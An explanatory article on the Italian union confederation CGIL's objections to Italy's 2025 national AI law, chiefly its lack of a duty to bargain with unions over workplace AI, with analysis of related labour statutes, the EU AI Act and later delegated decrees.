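# CGIL's criticism of Italy's national AI law over workers' rights

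## The union, the bill and the law

Law 132 of 23 September 2025 is Italy's national law on artificial intelligence. It sets general principles and rules for particular fields, including health care, the courts, public offices and work. The Confederazione Generale Italiana del Lavoro (CGIL), the country's largest union confederation, set out its objections in July 2024, when the law was still a government bill, and kept pressing its demands after Parliament passed it. CGIL's main complaint is that an employer who brings AI into a workplace has to inform the workers, at least in some cases, but does not have to negotiate with their unions.

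An employer can inform workers of a decision, or consult a union and hear its views first, and in either case still go ahead. Collective bargaining requires more, because unions and employers negotiate a binding agreement, whether nationally, for a sector or inside one company. In *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali*, a report for the daily Avvenire on the final vote in September 2025, Alfieri found that the text included a duty to inform but no new room for bargaining, and noted that CGIL had called it a missed opportunity.

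### CGIL, CISL and UIL

CGIL is a confederation, so workers join the union for their trade or sector, and that union belongs to CGIL. Fisac CGIL, the member union for bank and insurance staff, marked the confederation's 120th year in *CGIL 120 anni*, which dates CGIL to 1906. The news agency ANSA, in *CGIL says budget law cuts health school social security* (2024), calls it Italy's biggest union federation.

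CGIL is Italy's largest union confederation, but its lead is much smaller among active workers than in total membership. CGIL (2025) counted 5,172,844 members for 2024, of whom 2,753,824 were active workers and 2,419,020 were pensioners, Il Diario del Lavoro reported. The second-largest confederation, the Confederazione Italiana Sindacati Lavoratori (CISL), counted 4,189,433 members for 2025, of whom 2,592,432 were active, in *Iscritti Federazioni 2025* (2026). The comparison is rough because each confederation counts its own members and the years differ by one. CGIL leads by almost a million members overall, but by only about 160,000 among active workers, the people whose employers might introduce AI. The third confederation, the Unione Italiana del Lavoro (UIL), is smaller.

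The three unions often bargain together. In June 2026 they launched a joint platform for a framework agreement on bargaining and union representation, as Italpress reported in *Varata la piattaforma di Cgil, Cisl e Uil per un accordo quadro* (2026). They later signed such an agreement with Confindustria (the main employers' association) and twelve other employers' bodies. The rival union USB attacked the deal in *Ma quale convergenza?*, arguing that the deal protects the unions that already take part in bargaining.

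The confederations do not always act together when dealing with the government. CGIL held its own general strike on 20 November 2026, days after news of that agreement, and opposition leaders marched beside its general secretary, Maurizio Landini, according to il Giornale's *Il campo largo si accoda alla Cgil* (2026). The confederations also responded separately to the AI bill, with CISL (2025) filing its own memorandum when the Chamber of Deputies heard CGIL on 6 May 2025.

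### From bill to law

Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio presented the bill, which the Senate took up in 2024 as number 1146. The Senate committee for the environment, communications and technology examined it jointly with the committee for social affairs and labour. The committees had the bill by 4 July 2024, when Confartigianato, an association of craft businesses, addressed its comments to them in *Documento di osservazioni e proposte* (2024). CGIL wrote its first memorandum, *Disegno di Legge 1146* (2024), the same month.

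Both houses of Italy's parliament must approve an identical text, so a bill that one house amends goes back to the other. The Senate passed the AI bill on 20 March 2025 and sent it to the Chamber, where it became C. 2316. The Chamber assigned it to its committees for transport and for productive activities. Neither has labour as its main field, unlike one of the two Senate committees that handled the bill. CGIL addressed its second memorandum, *Audizione presso le Commissioni riunite IX e X* (2025), to the Chamber committees.

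The Chamber passed an amended version on 25 June 2025 by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions. The vote split almost exactly along party lines, as the breakdown in Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025) shows. Meloni's party, Fratelli d'Italia, cast 72 votes in favour, the Lega 31 and Forza Italia 25. The Democratic Party, whose research office compiled the breakdown, cast 50 votes against, and the Five Star Movement 32. One deputy from Fratelli d'Italia also voted against.

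The Democrats complained in the same dossier that the bill left out the protection of workers entirely. That is an exaggeration, since two of the bill's articles deal with work. The complaint put a large opposition party close to CGIL's position, but the opposition lacked a majority.

The bill returned to the Senate on 26 June 2025 as 1146-B. The two committees sent their text to the floor on 30 July, according to the Senato della Repubblica, and the Senate gave final approval on 17 September by 77 votes to 55, with 2 abstentions. The President of the Republic signed the law on 23 September, and the official journal published it on 25 September. It came into force on 10 October, according to the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

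In its 2024 memorandum, CGIL criticised Article 10, on the use of AI at work. In its 2025 memorandum, it criticised the same provision, which had become Article 11. The Senate had inserted a new Article 9, on the use of health data for research, which raised the number of each later article by one.

Some articles moved down by two places, so the Senate must have added another article further on. This was most likely Article 16, which authorises the government to write rules on the data and algorithms that developers use to train AI. The bill's title had the singular *delega* (a delegation of power to the government) in July 2024 and the plural *deleghe* after the Senate's vote.

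| Subject | Article in the bill of 2024 | Article from March 2025, and in the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of AI at work | 10 | 11 |
| Intellectual professions | 12 | 13 |
| AI in national cybersecurity | 16 | 18 |
| National AI authorities | 18 | 20 |
| Main delegation of powers to the government | 22 | 24 |

Others also overlooked the change. In one passage of their June 2025 dossier, the Democrats' researchers still placed the AI authorities in Article 18.

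### The work article

Article 11 of the law, on work, has three short paragraphs. The Chamber did not change the text the Senate had approved for any of them, as the side-by-side versions in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) show.

Under paragraph 1, as published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, AI is used at work to improve working conditions, protect workers' physical and mental integrity, and raise the quality of their work and their productivity, all in conformity with EU law. Italian statutes often put commands in the present tense, so a court could perhaps hold that employers may use AI only for these purposes. Even then, the limit would exclude little, because most employers who buy software can claim they want to raise productivity.

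Paragraph 2 requires the use of AI at work to be safe, reliable and transparent. It must not offend human dignity or breach the confidentiality of personal data. Employers must also inform workers when AI is in use. This information duty extends to the *committente*, a client who commissions work from someone who is not an employee, so it covers some freelance and contract workers too.

The employer or client must inform the worker about the use of AI only "in the cases and in the ways" set by Article 1-bis of Legislative Decree 152 of 1997. The duty would otherwise cover every use of AI at work, but its scope depends on this older provision, which the government drafted with other systems in mind.

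Paragraph 3 requires employers who use AI to organise work or manage the employment relationship to respect workers' inviolable rights without discriminating by sex, age, ethnic origin, religious belief, sexual orientation, political opinion, or personal, social and economic condition. The list omits union membership, and CGIL raised this in both memoranda.

The article contains no penalty of its own and does not mention unions or collective bargaining. Article 12, the law's other provision on work, creates the Observatory, a Labour Ministry body that is to monitor the adoption of AI in workplaces. The law leaves much further detail to delegated decrees, which the government writes within limits that Parliament sets.

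### The rules around it

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, sets common rules for AI across member states, with heavier duties for riskier systems. It applies in stages, and the first began on 2 February 2025.

Article 1 of the Italian law requires courts and officials to interpret it in line with the Act. Under Article 3, the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the Act. Alessio Butti, the government undersecretary responsible for innovation, told Alfieri that the law complemented the European regulation and provided a framework for separate measures on business, public offices, health and justice.

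The clause in Article 3 is a problem for CGIL's case, because a duty to bargain over AI would be an obligation that the Act does not impose. CGIL could answer that the duty would apply to employers in their role as employers, and would regulate labour relations rather than the technical requirements for AI systems. The wording of the clause does not settle whether it rules out such a duty.

Article 1-bis, which sets the scope of the information duty, predates the AI bill. The government added it to the 1997 decree in 2022, when it brought an EU directive on transparent working conditions into Italian law. It originally covered automated decision-making or monitoring systems that supply information relevant to hiring, managing or ending an employment relationship, assigning tasks, or watching and evaluating workers. In 2023 the government narrowed it to the fully automated ones.

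That leaves a mismatch, which CGIL pointed out as early as July 2024. The law borrows the Act's definition of AI, which is roughly an automated system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Many systems fit that definition without being fully automated decision or monitoring systems. But a simple program that docks pay by a fixed rule for every late clock-in could be fully automated without being AI in the Act's sense.

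Paragraph 6 of Article 1-bis matters most to the unions. It requires the employer to give union representatives the same information as the individual worker. The AI law's work article mentions only the worker, though its reference to the "cases" and "ways" of Article 1-bis may be enough to make paragraph 6 apply. Either way, paragraph 6 still binds employers who use the fully automated systems it was written for. CGIL wanted the law to name the unions expressly. But even on the most generous reading, paragraph 6 gives union representatives a right to information and no right to an agreement.

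Article 4 of the Workers' Statute (Law 300 of 1970) covers cameras and other tools that allow remote monitoring of workers. An employer may install them only for organisational or production needs, for safety at work or to protect company property, and must first reach an agreement with the union representatives. If they cannot agree, the employer can ask the labour inspectorate for authorisation.

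Article 4 therefore gives the unions real bargaining power but not a veto. CGIL's 2025 memorandum treated the article as requiring collective bargaining and a union agreement before employers introduce certain AI tools. That is a fair description of the normal route, though it leaves out the inspectorate. Article 4 also exempts the tools workers use to do their jobs and devices that record entry and attendance.

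An employer's duties to the unions therefore depend heavily on what the software does. For example, if a warehouse program assigns each picker's next task and measures their pace with no supervisor involved, it is a fully automated system, and Article 1-bis requires the employer to inform both the workers and their representatives. Because the program measures pace, Article 4 probably applies too, which means the employer also needs an agreement or an authorisation. However, a company might argue that the handheld scanner collecting the data is just a work tool.

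A program that ranks job applicants for a manager is harder to classify. The employer can say that the system is not fully automated because a person makes the choice. An applicant can reply that Article 1-bis covers systems that merely supply information relevant to hiring, and that the program produced the ranking without human help. An assistant that drafts letters for office staff is plainly AI, but if it neither evaluates the staff nor makes decisions about them, the employer probably doesn't have to notify them under Article 1-bis or obtain an agreement under Article 4.

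## CGIL's objections to the article on work

CGIL does not oppose AI at work as such. In 2024 it accepted that AI can spare people risky, tiring or repetitive tasks, and in 2025 it added that AI can raise productivity. It objected to how the government had written the article on work and to what the government had left out. In its May 2025 memorandum, CGIL repeated most of its July 2024 criticisms almost word for word but asked for considerably more.

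### Purposes and guarantees

CGIL found the purposes in paragraph 1, such as higher productivity, too general for a list that is supposed to justify some uses of AI and exclude others.

Labour lawyers disagree about whether paragraph 1 limits employers at all. Dagnino (2024), in *Intelligenza Artificiale, lavoro e diritto interno*, thought a court could read the list in the government's original bill as exhaustive, though the government had probably not intended that. Judges would then have to determine an employer's real purpose, which is hard. Ingrao and Marinelli, in *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto del lavoro*, a commentary on the enacted law, reject this strict reading because it would outlaw any use of AI outside the list, even if it harmed no worker. They treat the paragraph as a guide to interpreting other rules. CGIL's criticism holds under either reading, since even the strict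 one would rule out very little.

CGIL also called the guarantees in paragraph 2 generic, and complained that the two laws behind them, the AI Act and Article 1-bis, do not match. Dagnino found that these laws cover different uses as well as different technologies. For example, the Act lists software that targets job advertisements at particular people as high-risk. Article 1-bis covers information relevant to hiring, and a court would have to stretch that phrase to include an advertisement. He argued that reading the Italian text in line with EU law could not close these gaps, and recommended rewriting Article 1-bis to cover both sets of technologies. CISL also asked the Chamber to revise Article 1-bis, which it considered too narrow.

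Ingrao and Marinelli go further and complain that "transparency" in the work article has no content because the article doesn't mention the data or metrics a system uses. That seems too harsh for cases in which Article 1-bis applies. Manfredini and Ryolo (2026) explain in *Uso di intelligenza artificiale e informativa a dipendenti e sindacato* that the employer must then describe in writing how the system works, the main parameters and categories of data behind it, its accuracy, and any discriminatory effects of the metrics. Workers can ask for more information, and the employer has thirty days to answer. The weakness is that many systems fall outside this duty, and perhaps that few workers could understand the answer.

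### Human supervision

Paragraph 3 is worded so that AI itself "guarantees" respect for workers' inviolable rights in the organisation and management of the employment relationship. CGIL objected that this wording seemed to hand that organisation and management to AI, and wanted the text to make human supervision central.

The worry about how courts will rule is probably exaggerated, because Article 3 of the law already requires human oversight and respect for human decision-making in general, as CISL noted in its memorandum. But Dagnino observed that the bill expressly protected human decisions in health care, the courts, public offices and the intellectual professions by limiting AI to a supporting role or to specified tasks. It is still odd that the article on work has no equivalent sentence about a manager who disciplines or dismisses someone on a program's advice.

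### Union membership and the rider rulings

CGIL wanted paragraph 3 to mention the freedom to join a union. It described the paragraph's list as inviolable rights, though the list sets out forbidden grounds of discrimination. CGIL called the addition indispensable because courts in Bologna, Palermo and Turin had found that systems organising food deliveries discriminated against riders who joined strikes. It did not date the rulings or name the parties.

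The Bologna case, decided in December 2020, fits that description well. Deliveroo ranked riders by reliability and availability at peak times, and let those with higher scores book shifts earlier. Riders who cancelled a shift late or failed to log in lost points whatever the reason, so those on strike lost points just like those who simply didn't turn up. The court held that this was indirect discrimination and ordered Deliveroo to pay 50,000 euros to the CGIL unions that had sued. In November 2023 a Palermo court also found discrimination in the score that Glovo, another delivery company, used to give riders access to shifts.

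The Turin ruling is harder to match with CGIL's account. Ingrao and Marinelli cite decisions from Turin (5 August 2023) and Palermo (20 June 2023), but both concern a different subject, the scope of the employer's duty to give information about algorithms. Magnani (2025), in *Intelligenza artificiale, diritti di informazione e nuove forme di partecipazione sindacale*, discusses the same Palermo decision and a Turin one of March 2024. She explains that unions sued delivery companies under Article 28 of the Workers' Statute, which forbids anti-union conduct, and that the judges limited the companies' use of trade secrecy to justify withholding information. CGIL may have had another Turin ruling in mind.

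The discrimination rulings also weaken the case that adding union membership was indispensable. The Bologna and Palermo courts protected strikers years before Italy had an AI law. Article 15 of the Workers' Statute, which CISL cited in its own comments, already forbids discrimination over union membership or strikes. Ingrao and Marinelli regard the list in paragraph 3 as an incomplete repetition of existing bans. The government could easily have added union membership to the list, but this would probably have changed few judgments.

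### From discussion to prior agreement

In July 2024 CGIL asked for AI to be introduced into workplaces after discussion between the parties, with adequate information for the workers concerned. In May 2025 it asked for a process "che si concluda con un accordo tra le parti" (that ends in an agreement between the parties). It now wanted information, agreements and compulsory involvement of the parties to be the starting point in every workplace, and called for negotiations in the affected sectors as well as individual companies.

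CGIL changed its complaint about the information duty in the same way. In 2024 it said paragraph 2 lacked a reference to informing union representatives and holding discussions with them, and cited paragraph 6 of Article 1-bis. In 2025 it added the word "agreement" but kept the same citation. Paragraph 6 requires only information, so even if Parliament had copied it in full into the work article, the prior agreement CGIL was by then asking for would have needed a new rule.

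Two requests on health and safety were also new in 2025. The AI Act bans systems that recognise emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. CGIL cited the European Commission's guidelines of 4 February 2025 on that exception and argued that an Italian employer would need a union agreement under Article 4 of the Workers' Statute before relying on it. This is plausible for a camera that checks drivers' faces for tiredness, since it plainly allows remote monitoring, though the inspectorate's authorisation could replace the agreement.

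CGIL also wanted employers to assess the risks of an AI tool before introducing it and to keep assessing them afterwards, with the company doctor monitoring the effects. It based this demand on Legislative Decree 81 of 2008, Italy's general law on workplace safety. CGIL was mostly asking employers to apply an existing duty to a new kind of equipment.

The memorandum leaves open what happens if the parties cannot agree. Taken literally, the demand gives the union a veto, which is more than Article 4 gives it. *Intervista dei sindacati sull'IA* (Sinopoli, Lai and Gennaro, 2025), an interview with speakers from CGIL, CISL and UIL respectively, gives some idea of how a stronger union role could work. Francesco Sinopoli, who heads CGIL's research foundation, proposed a compulsory assessment before any system is installed and a joint committee of union representatives and management. The committee's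 opinion would bind the company, and it could suspend a system that threatened health, discriminated or breached job classifications. He also wanted a national framework law with binding consultation. But he was speaking for the foundation, and none of these proposals appear in the memorandum's pages on work.

In Germany, according to Magnani, a 2021 reform gives works councils (the elected bodies that represent a company's staff) a right of co-decision when an employer uses AI to choose whom to hire, transfer, regrade or dismiss. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration body can step in. A similar rule in Italy would give CGIL most of what it wants without letting either side block a decision indefinitely.

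### What the unions already have

Whether CGIL was right that the work article leaves out the unions depends on which right is at issue. On the right to information, CGIL was mostly wrong. Manfredini and Ryolo report that, in the prevailing opinion, the article's general reference to Article 1-bis includes paragraph 6, which requires employers to inform union representatives. Ingrao and Marinelli criticise the article for ignoring the collective side of information, but they also stress that it leaves the unions' existing information rights intact. An employer who fails to inform the unions under paragraph 6 risks a fine of 400 to 1,500 euros for each month of the breach, which is not much of a deterrent for a large company.

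It is harder to determine which AI systems employers must disclose. Manfredini and Ryolo accept that the 2023 amendment to Article 1-bis in principle excluded any system with human intervention in the decision or the monitoring. But they interpret the "cases" of Article 1-bis as the employment decisions it lists, regardless of the degree of automation. They therefore conclude that the AI law now requires employers to give notice of any AI that affects hiring, tasks, evaluation and similar matters, even if it is not fully automated.

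Ingrao and Marinelli reach the same result by relying on the rider decisions on information, but their own footnote describes those decisions more narrowly. The courts disregarded human intervention before the system's decision, such as entering data, but still excluded systems in which a person intervenes during or after the decision. That leaves out much office software, where someone approves what the program suggests. An employer who wants to disclose nothing still has an arguable case, and CGIL's complaint about the mismatch was a good one.

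CGIL's comments on the work article did not mention that Italian unions also have a general right to consultation. This right comes from EU Directive 2002/14, which Italy implemented in 2007 for companies with at least 50 employees, and it covers decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. According to Magnani, the employer gives timely information, the representatives state an opinion, the two sides meet, and the employer gives a reasoned reply. In her view, the directive already covered AI in a rudimentary form, although Italian companies do not always have a representative body to consult.

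A right to an agreement exists only under Article 4 of the Workers' Statute, and lawyers disagree sharply about how much the article covers. Magnani reports both sides. Some, including the labour lawyer Marco Peruzzi, think the exemption for work tools excludes nearly all algorithmic management from Article 4, because the monitoring happens through those tools. Others reply that an AI system usually combines work tools with tools of control, so the employer needs an agreement for the whole system. On that view, unions can already negotiate the system's logic, data and human supervision.

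Magnani calls this a forced reading of an old rule. Article 4 covers the monitoring of workers, while much of what AI does is make decisions about them, and she points out that Germany had to amend its statute to cover AI. Manfredini and Ryolo are closer to the unions. They think the tools that trigger the information duty very often allow remote monitoring and are almost never indispensable for doing the work. They also describe a practical route to negotiation, in which a union learns of a system through the compulsory notice, asks to examine it, and then demands an agreement under Article 4. Breaching that article can bring criminal penalties.

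The unions have a right to an agreement when AI monitors people, but probably not when it only helps make decisions about them. CGIL's central claim is correct for the second set of cases, which may well be larger.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. The high-risk list includes AI for selecting staff, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on individual behaviour, and evaluating performance. Listed systems do not have to be fully automated, so the Act applies to many that Article 1-bis may not cover.

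Dagnino's timetable had this duty apply from August 2026, 24 months after the Act entered into force. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the date for employment systems to December 2027 at the latest. Any delay makes the gaps in the Italian information duty matter more, because unions have to rely on that duty in the meantime.

Even when it applies, Article 26(7) only requires employers to provide information. Carinci and Ingrao, in *L'impatto dell'AI Act sul diritto del lavoro*, criticise the Act for giving no legal support to union participation or collective bargaining. Magnani is more forgiving. She argues that it would have been extraordinary for the EU to impose joint decisions, because industrial relations differ so much across Europe.

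Article 2(11) of the EU AI Act lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, or encourage more favourable collective agreements. A duty to bargain would easily fit within that permission. The obstacle therefore comes from Italian law, where a clause in Article 3 rules out obligations beyond those in the Act. Parliament could have written an exception to that clause into the article on work.

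### A warehouse rota

Suppose a warehouse with 80 employees buys an AI program that drafts the weekly shifts. It uses expected orders, past attendance and each picker's speed, and a manager checks the draft and signs it.

It is uncertain whether the company has a duty to inform workers, because a manager signs each draft after the program produces it. The company can argue that the system is therefore not fully automated and that Article 1-bis does not apply. The union can rely on the wider reading of the article, or try to show that the manager signs every draft unread, which would make the human role a formality. The union has a stronger position under Article 4, because the program tracks individual speed. It would mostly lose that argument if the company dropped the speed data and used only order forecasts and the hours people say they can work. The individual data also makes the program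 likely to be high-risk under the AI Act.

| Step | Under the law | Under CGIL's 2025 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informing the pickers | Uncertain under Article 1-bis; compulsory under the AI Act, once that duty applies, if the system is high-risk | Compulsory |
| Informing union representatives | Same as for the pickers | Compulsory |
| Consulting the union | Compulsory if the program substantially changes the organisation of work | Part of the process leading to an agreement |
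| Agreement before use | Necessary if the program allows remote monitoring, unless the inspectorate authorises it | Always necessary |
| Assessing health risks | Covered by general safety law | Before introduction, then continuously |

With a prior agreement, the pickers' union could insist that the program ignore absences for strikes or illness, and could set how many days' notice people get of their shifts. Under the current law, the company might have to explain how the program treats those absences, but could then leave it unchanged. The drawback of CGIL's proposal is that the company would need an agreement even for the version without individual data, which is hardly more intrusive than a spreadsheet.

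### CISL, UIL and the government

CISL told the same Chamber committees in May 2025 that the country needed simpler and better-organised rules more than additional binding ones. It thought participatory agreements and soft law (codes of conduct and similar non-binding standards) were the most suitable tools. It argued that AI is open-ended, hard to predict and able to regulate every small phase of a job, so unions and employers have to manage it together as it changes. That is a fair point against relying on a single agreement at the start, because a scheduling program may behave quite differently after an update. CGIL's memorandum contains nothing about reopening an agreement.

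CISL wanted Parliament to strengthen paragraph 6 of the bill's Article 1-bis so that information would come before a system was introduced, followed by consultation. Both confederations therefore thought the unions' role was too weak, but they disagreed on whether the law should require consultation or an agreement. After the law passed, CISL's metalworkers' union, FIM-CISL, took a similar position in its *Manifesto per il governo dell'AI* (2026), which calls for rights to information and consultation for workplace representatives and unions.

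In the joint interview, Marco Lai of CISL's study centre warned that another specific law on AI could duplicate existing rules. He cited agreements unions had already negotiated, including a national contract for dubbing in December 2023 and a joint committee on new technology in banking the month before. These agreements show that unions can bargain over AI without a statutory duty, but they are weaker evidence about companies where the union has little power. Sinopoli complained in the same interview that consultation inside companies is often a formality or does not happen. Magnani saw little enthusiasm among Italian associations for the 2020 European framework agreement on digital work, which provides for involvement before, during and after the introduction of AI.

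UIL's stated position is closer to CGIL's. Francesco Maria Gennaro, speaking for UIL in the joint interview, said bargaining must come before a company adopts the technology, and individual transparency and information rights could be deeply insufficient. He wanted both strong legislation and strong bargaining. But he did not comment on the wording of the work article or ask for a statutory veto, so his answers do not amount to support for CGIL's demand for prior agreement.

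The government's best-known reply appeared in the Avvenire report that included CGIL's "missed opportunity" remark. Alfieri gave no date or document for the remark. He then explained that the work article only restates existing information duties and may leave workers to face alone the automation that affects their pace, evaluations and careers. It is unclear how much of that explanation is CGIL's and how much is his own.

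Butti told the newspaper that it was wrong to call the law generic, in answer to unnamed observers who thought the real rules would come only with the delegated decrees. He cited a billion euros of public investment for start-ups and innovative projects, the choice of two existing agencies (AgID and ACN), and references to ethical and social principles in line with the Constitution. None of his examples concerned employment, and he did not address the missing duty to bargain.

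## CGIL's objections on oversight, training and self-employed workers

CGIL objected to the two agencies that the law names as AI authorities, and to how much the law leaves to later government decrees. It also criticised how the law handles penalties, training, public offices, sex discrimination and professionals, and wanted more from the Observatory than the bill provided for.

### AgID and ACN

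The AI Act requires each country to have a notifying authority, which supervises the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and a market surveillance authority, which checks the systems themselves. Italy made AgID the notifying authority and ACN the market surveillance authority.

In 2024 CGIL argued that AgID and ACN are offshoots of the prime minister's office and depend entirely on the government, whereas the EU AI Act calls for independent authorities. It also objected to the same agencies both promoting the AI industry and policing it. In 2025 CGIL cited a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814, which it said the European Commission had sent Italy on 5 November 2024. By CGIL's account, the opinion found that the two agencies did not seem independent enough because of their governmental nature. CGIL also listed the prime minister's military adviser and the intelligence services as part of ACN,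 and said this increased its doubts about what might happen to workplace data.

The Act is less strict than CGIL suggested. Article 70 requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but does not expressly require a body outside the government. An agency under the prime minister could in principle meet that requirement, though it would be harder to trust when investigating the state as an employer.

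In a June 2026 statement on its draft decrees, the cabinet defended the arrangement (Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026). It called for clear, cooperative and proportionate governance, with AgID and ACN at the centre and specialist authorities beside them. The Bank of Italy and the regulators for markets and insurance would supervise high-risk AI in financial services, and the Garante would deal with policing, borders, justice and democracy. The cabinet also stressed its constant dialogue with the Commission and said the decrees took account of all the points raised in it. But it did not explain how AgID and ACN would be independent of the government. In 2025, CGIL had already dismissed the role for financial regulators because it did not change the nature of the two agencies.

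Employment is not one of the special fields of the Garante or the financial regulators. The Garante keeps its ordinary powers over workers' personal data, but ACN is presumably responsible for product supervision of high-risk AI used at work.

CGIL wanted Italy to set up a separate AI authority, as it had once done with the Garante, perhaps with existing independent authorities working together. It also wanted more staff, money and equipment for the Garante and other regulators, and working links between them and the unions. In 2024 CGIL wrote that the state had for years left the labour inspectorate to "agonizzare" (lie dying) on scarce resources. It repeated the complaint in the 2025 version without using that word.

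Funding the inspectorate might help workers more than creating a new authority. Suppose a retailer uses AI to score its sales staff. ACN could check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and the Garante could check whether the retailer handles personal data lawfully. But the inspectorate is the body that can fine the retailer for failing to give notice under Article 1-bis, and it decides on monitoring tools when the unions refuse to agree. The Labour Ministry supervises the inspectorate, and CGIL did not object to that. A new authority would also have taken time to set up, when CGIL was complaining that the bill's timetable was too slow.

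### The delegated decrees

CGIL objected to giving the government such wide powers over a technology that would deeply change work and society. It would have preferred Parliament to write the rules after a debate with unions, employers, universities and independent authorities. It also pointed out that Article 20 of the bill named the AI authorities but left their functions to a decree due within twelve months, although the most urgent parts of the AI Act had applied since February 2025.

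By December 2026 the government had approved two decrees under Article 24. The cabinet adopted both drafts on 10 June 2026. The draft on authorities and training reached the Senate on 3 July, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). The data protection authority, Garante Privacy, issued its opinion on 14 July in *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026). The cabinet gave both decrees final approval on 4 August, according to a summary by the builders' association ANCE, *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026). After final approval, a decree needs only the President's signature and publication in the official journal.

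Parliament therefore had about a month to examine the first draft, and could only give an opinion on it. Other unions shared CGIL's unease about this way of making rules. USB, a rival union, demanded talks with unions and employers that were more than a bureaucratic formality in *L'IA non è roba loro, il Governo convochi le parti sociali* (2026).

One of the decrees deals with police use of AI and with civil and criminal liability. The other, whose title mentions only authorities and training, also contains a new rule on work. According to the Consiglio dei Ministri, employers may not hire, discipline or dismiss anyone, or change the employment relationship, solely on the basis of automated processing. A person with the power to decide must make the final decision. Workers can ask for a clear explanation, which must state any influence the AI had and the main parameters considered. A dismissal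 that breaks the ban is void, which under Italian law normally means the worker gets the job back.

This gives CGIL part of the human supervision it had asked for. It also slightly weakens CGIL's objection to the decrees, because the government used one to add a protection that Parliament had left out of the work article. But the ban applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A manager who has real authority and usually follows the program's advice can probably keep doing so. The cabinet's outline gives the unions no part in the process, let alone the prior agreement CGIL wanted.

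The cabinet also narrowed the rule between June and August. According to ANCE, the final text specifies that searching for and selecting applications are not final hiring decisions, even when a candidate is excluded from the later stages. A program could therefore reject 900 of 1,000 applicants without breaching this ban, although the general limits on automated decisions in EU data protection law might still apply.

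### Penalties

CGIL accepted that the planned penalties were heavy, but objected that they essentially covered only deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and crimes against institutions. It said they neglected the harm that unlawful uses of AI can do to citizens, children and workers, who have far less power than the companies that make or use the systems.

That is broadly right. Article 26 of the law makes it a crime to harm someone by spreading deepfakes of them without consent, punishable by one to five years in prison, and raises the penalty for attacks on citizens' political rights that involve AI. It contains no offence aimed at employers. The article also adds a general aggravating circumstance for crimes in which AI was an insidious means, which could cover some crimes against workers, but most breaches of labour law are not crimes.

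The decree on authorities does little to change this. It makes automated dismissals void, but the cabinet's outline mentions no such consequence for automated transfers or disciplinary measures. The government also used an option in the AI Act to set lower maximum fines than the European ones, which is not what CGIL wanted. It described this as a way to match each fine to a company's responsibility in the supply chain.

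### Training and public offices

CGIL wanted public money for the *fondi interprofessionali*, joint funds through which unions and employers pay for employee training. It wanted this support to be available even if a company had not cut back its activity or put staff on income-support schemes, so that people could learn to use a new system before it threatened their jobs. In its comments on copyright, CGIL proposed that AI developers and their clients pay into a collective scheme for authors, and added that the same method could help fund workers' training.

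The June 2026 outline from the Consiglio dei Ministri promised adults courses in AI, recognition of their existing skills, and help with retraining and returning to work. The only sum in its pages on training was 100 million euros for schoolteachers, under a plan that also covers social media and digital addiction. The outline did not mention the joint funds.

CGIL had a similar objection about public offices, which the bill required to introduce AI with the money, people and equipment they already had. CGIL said modernising public administration was impossible without more of all three. It also asked how the plan fitted with Italy's EU-funded recovery programme. In 2025 it also criticised agreements between ministries and big technology companies for AI tools, training and infrastructure, because it regarded these as essential public services.

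The decree provides basic AI training for all public employees and more advanced courses for managers and specialists. This addresses part of the complaint about training, but not the complaint about staff numbers. For example, even with trained employees, an office that uses AI to sort benefit claims needs enough staff to have time to check the results.

Public-sector unions have won a stronger position than the law gives them, because the state, as an employer, has accepted a form of bargaining that the law does not require of employers. FP CGIL's *Intelligenza artificiale sì, ma regolamentata* (2026), a leaflet from CGIL's public-sector union, describes the AI clauses in the provisional 2025–2027 contract for central government staff. Before introducing AI, an office has to tell the unions its purpose, the data involved and the possible effects on workloads, performance, and health and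 safety. The two sides then discuss the general criteria that affect the employment relationship. If the system affects the quality of work or the organisation of services, local bargaining begins.

### Sex discrimination

CGIL said the bill addressed disability but had no comparable provisions for women. Only the general principles in Article 3 and the article on work mentioned sex discrimination, both in generic terms. CGIL asked for ways to prevent and monitor discriminatory AI and to challenge its effects. It also wanted the health provisions to guard against bias in research data, a known problem in medicine.

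The complaint goes too far on legal remedies. Italy's equal opportunities code already forbids direct and indirect sex discrimination at work, whatever tool the employer uses, and eases the burden of proof for the person who sues. Ingrao and Marinelli also think labour law has considerable capacity to adapt existing protections to AI.

CGIL's objections about prevention and monitoring were stronger. A woman who loses a promotion because a program lowers her score for career breaks may never learn why. The new right to an explanation could help her if the promotion counts as a change to the employment relationship. It is less likely to help a woman whose job application the program rejects at the first stage, because of the exception for selecting candidates. A check before use would be most valuable in recruitment, because rejected applicants rarely know how the others fared.

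### Professionals

Article 13 of the law lets lawyers, architects and other professionals use AI only to support work that remains mainly human, and requires them to tell clients about it in clear language. CGIL welcomed the emphasis on human work but objected that the article treats professionals only as suppliers with duties to clients, although many also depend for their living on the companies that commission their work. For example, the article does not cover cases where a company offers a translator half the fee because software now produces the first draft, or shortens a consultant's contract because research takes less time.

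The law partly addresses this side of self-employment, since its information duty also covers some contractors. But that duty would not help the translator, whose problem is the price.

CGIL also doubted that the duty to tell clients about AI use would work, because nobody had a clear role in checking compliance and software could already make AI text pass as human. It suggested watermarking, which adds a digital mark showing where content came from.

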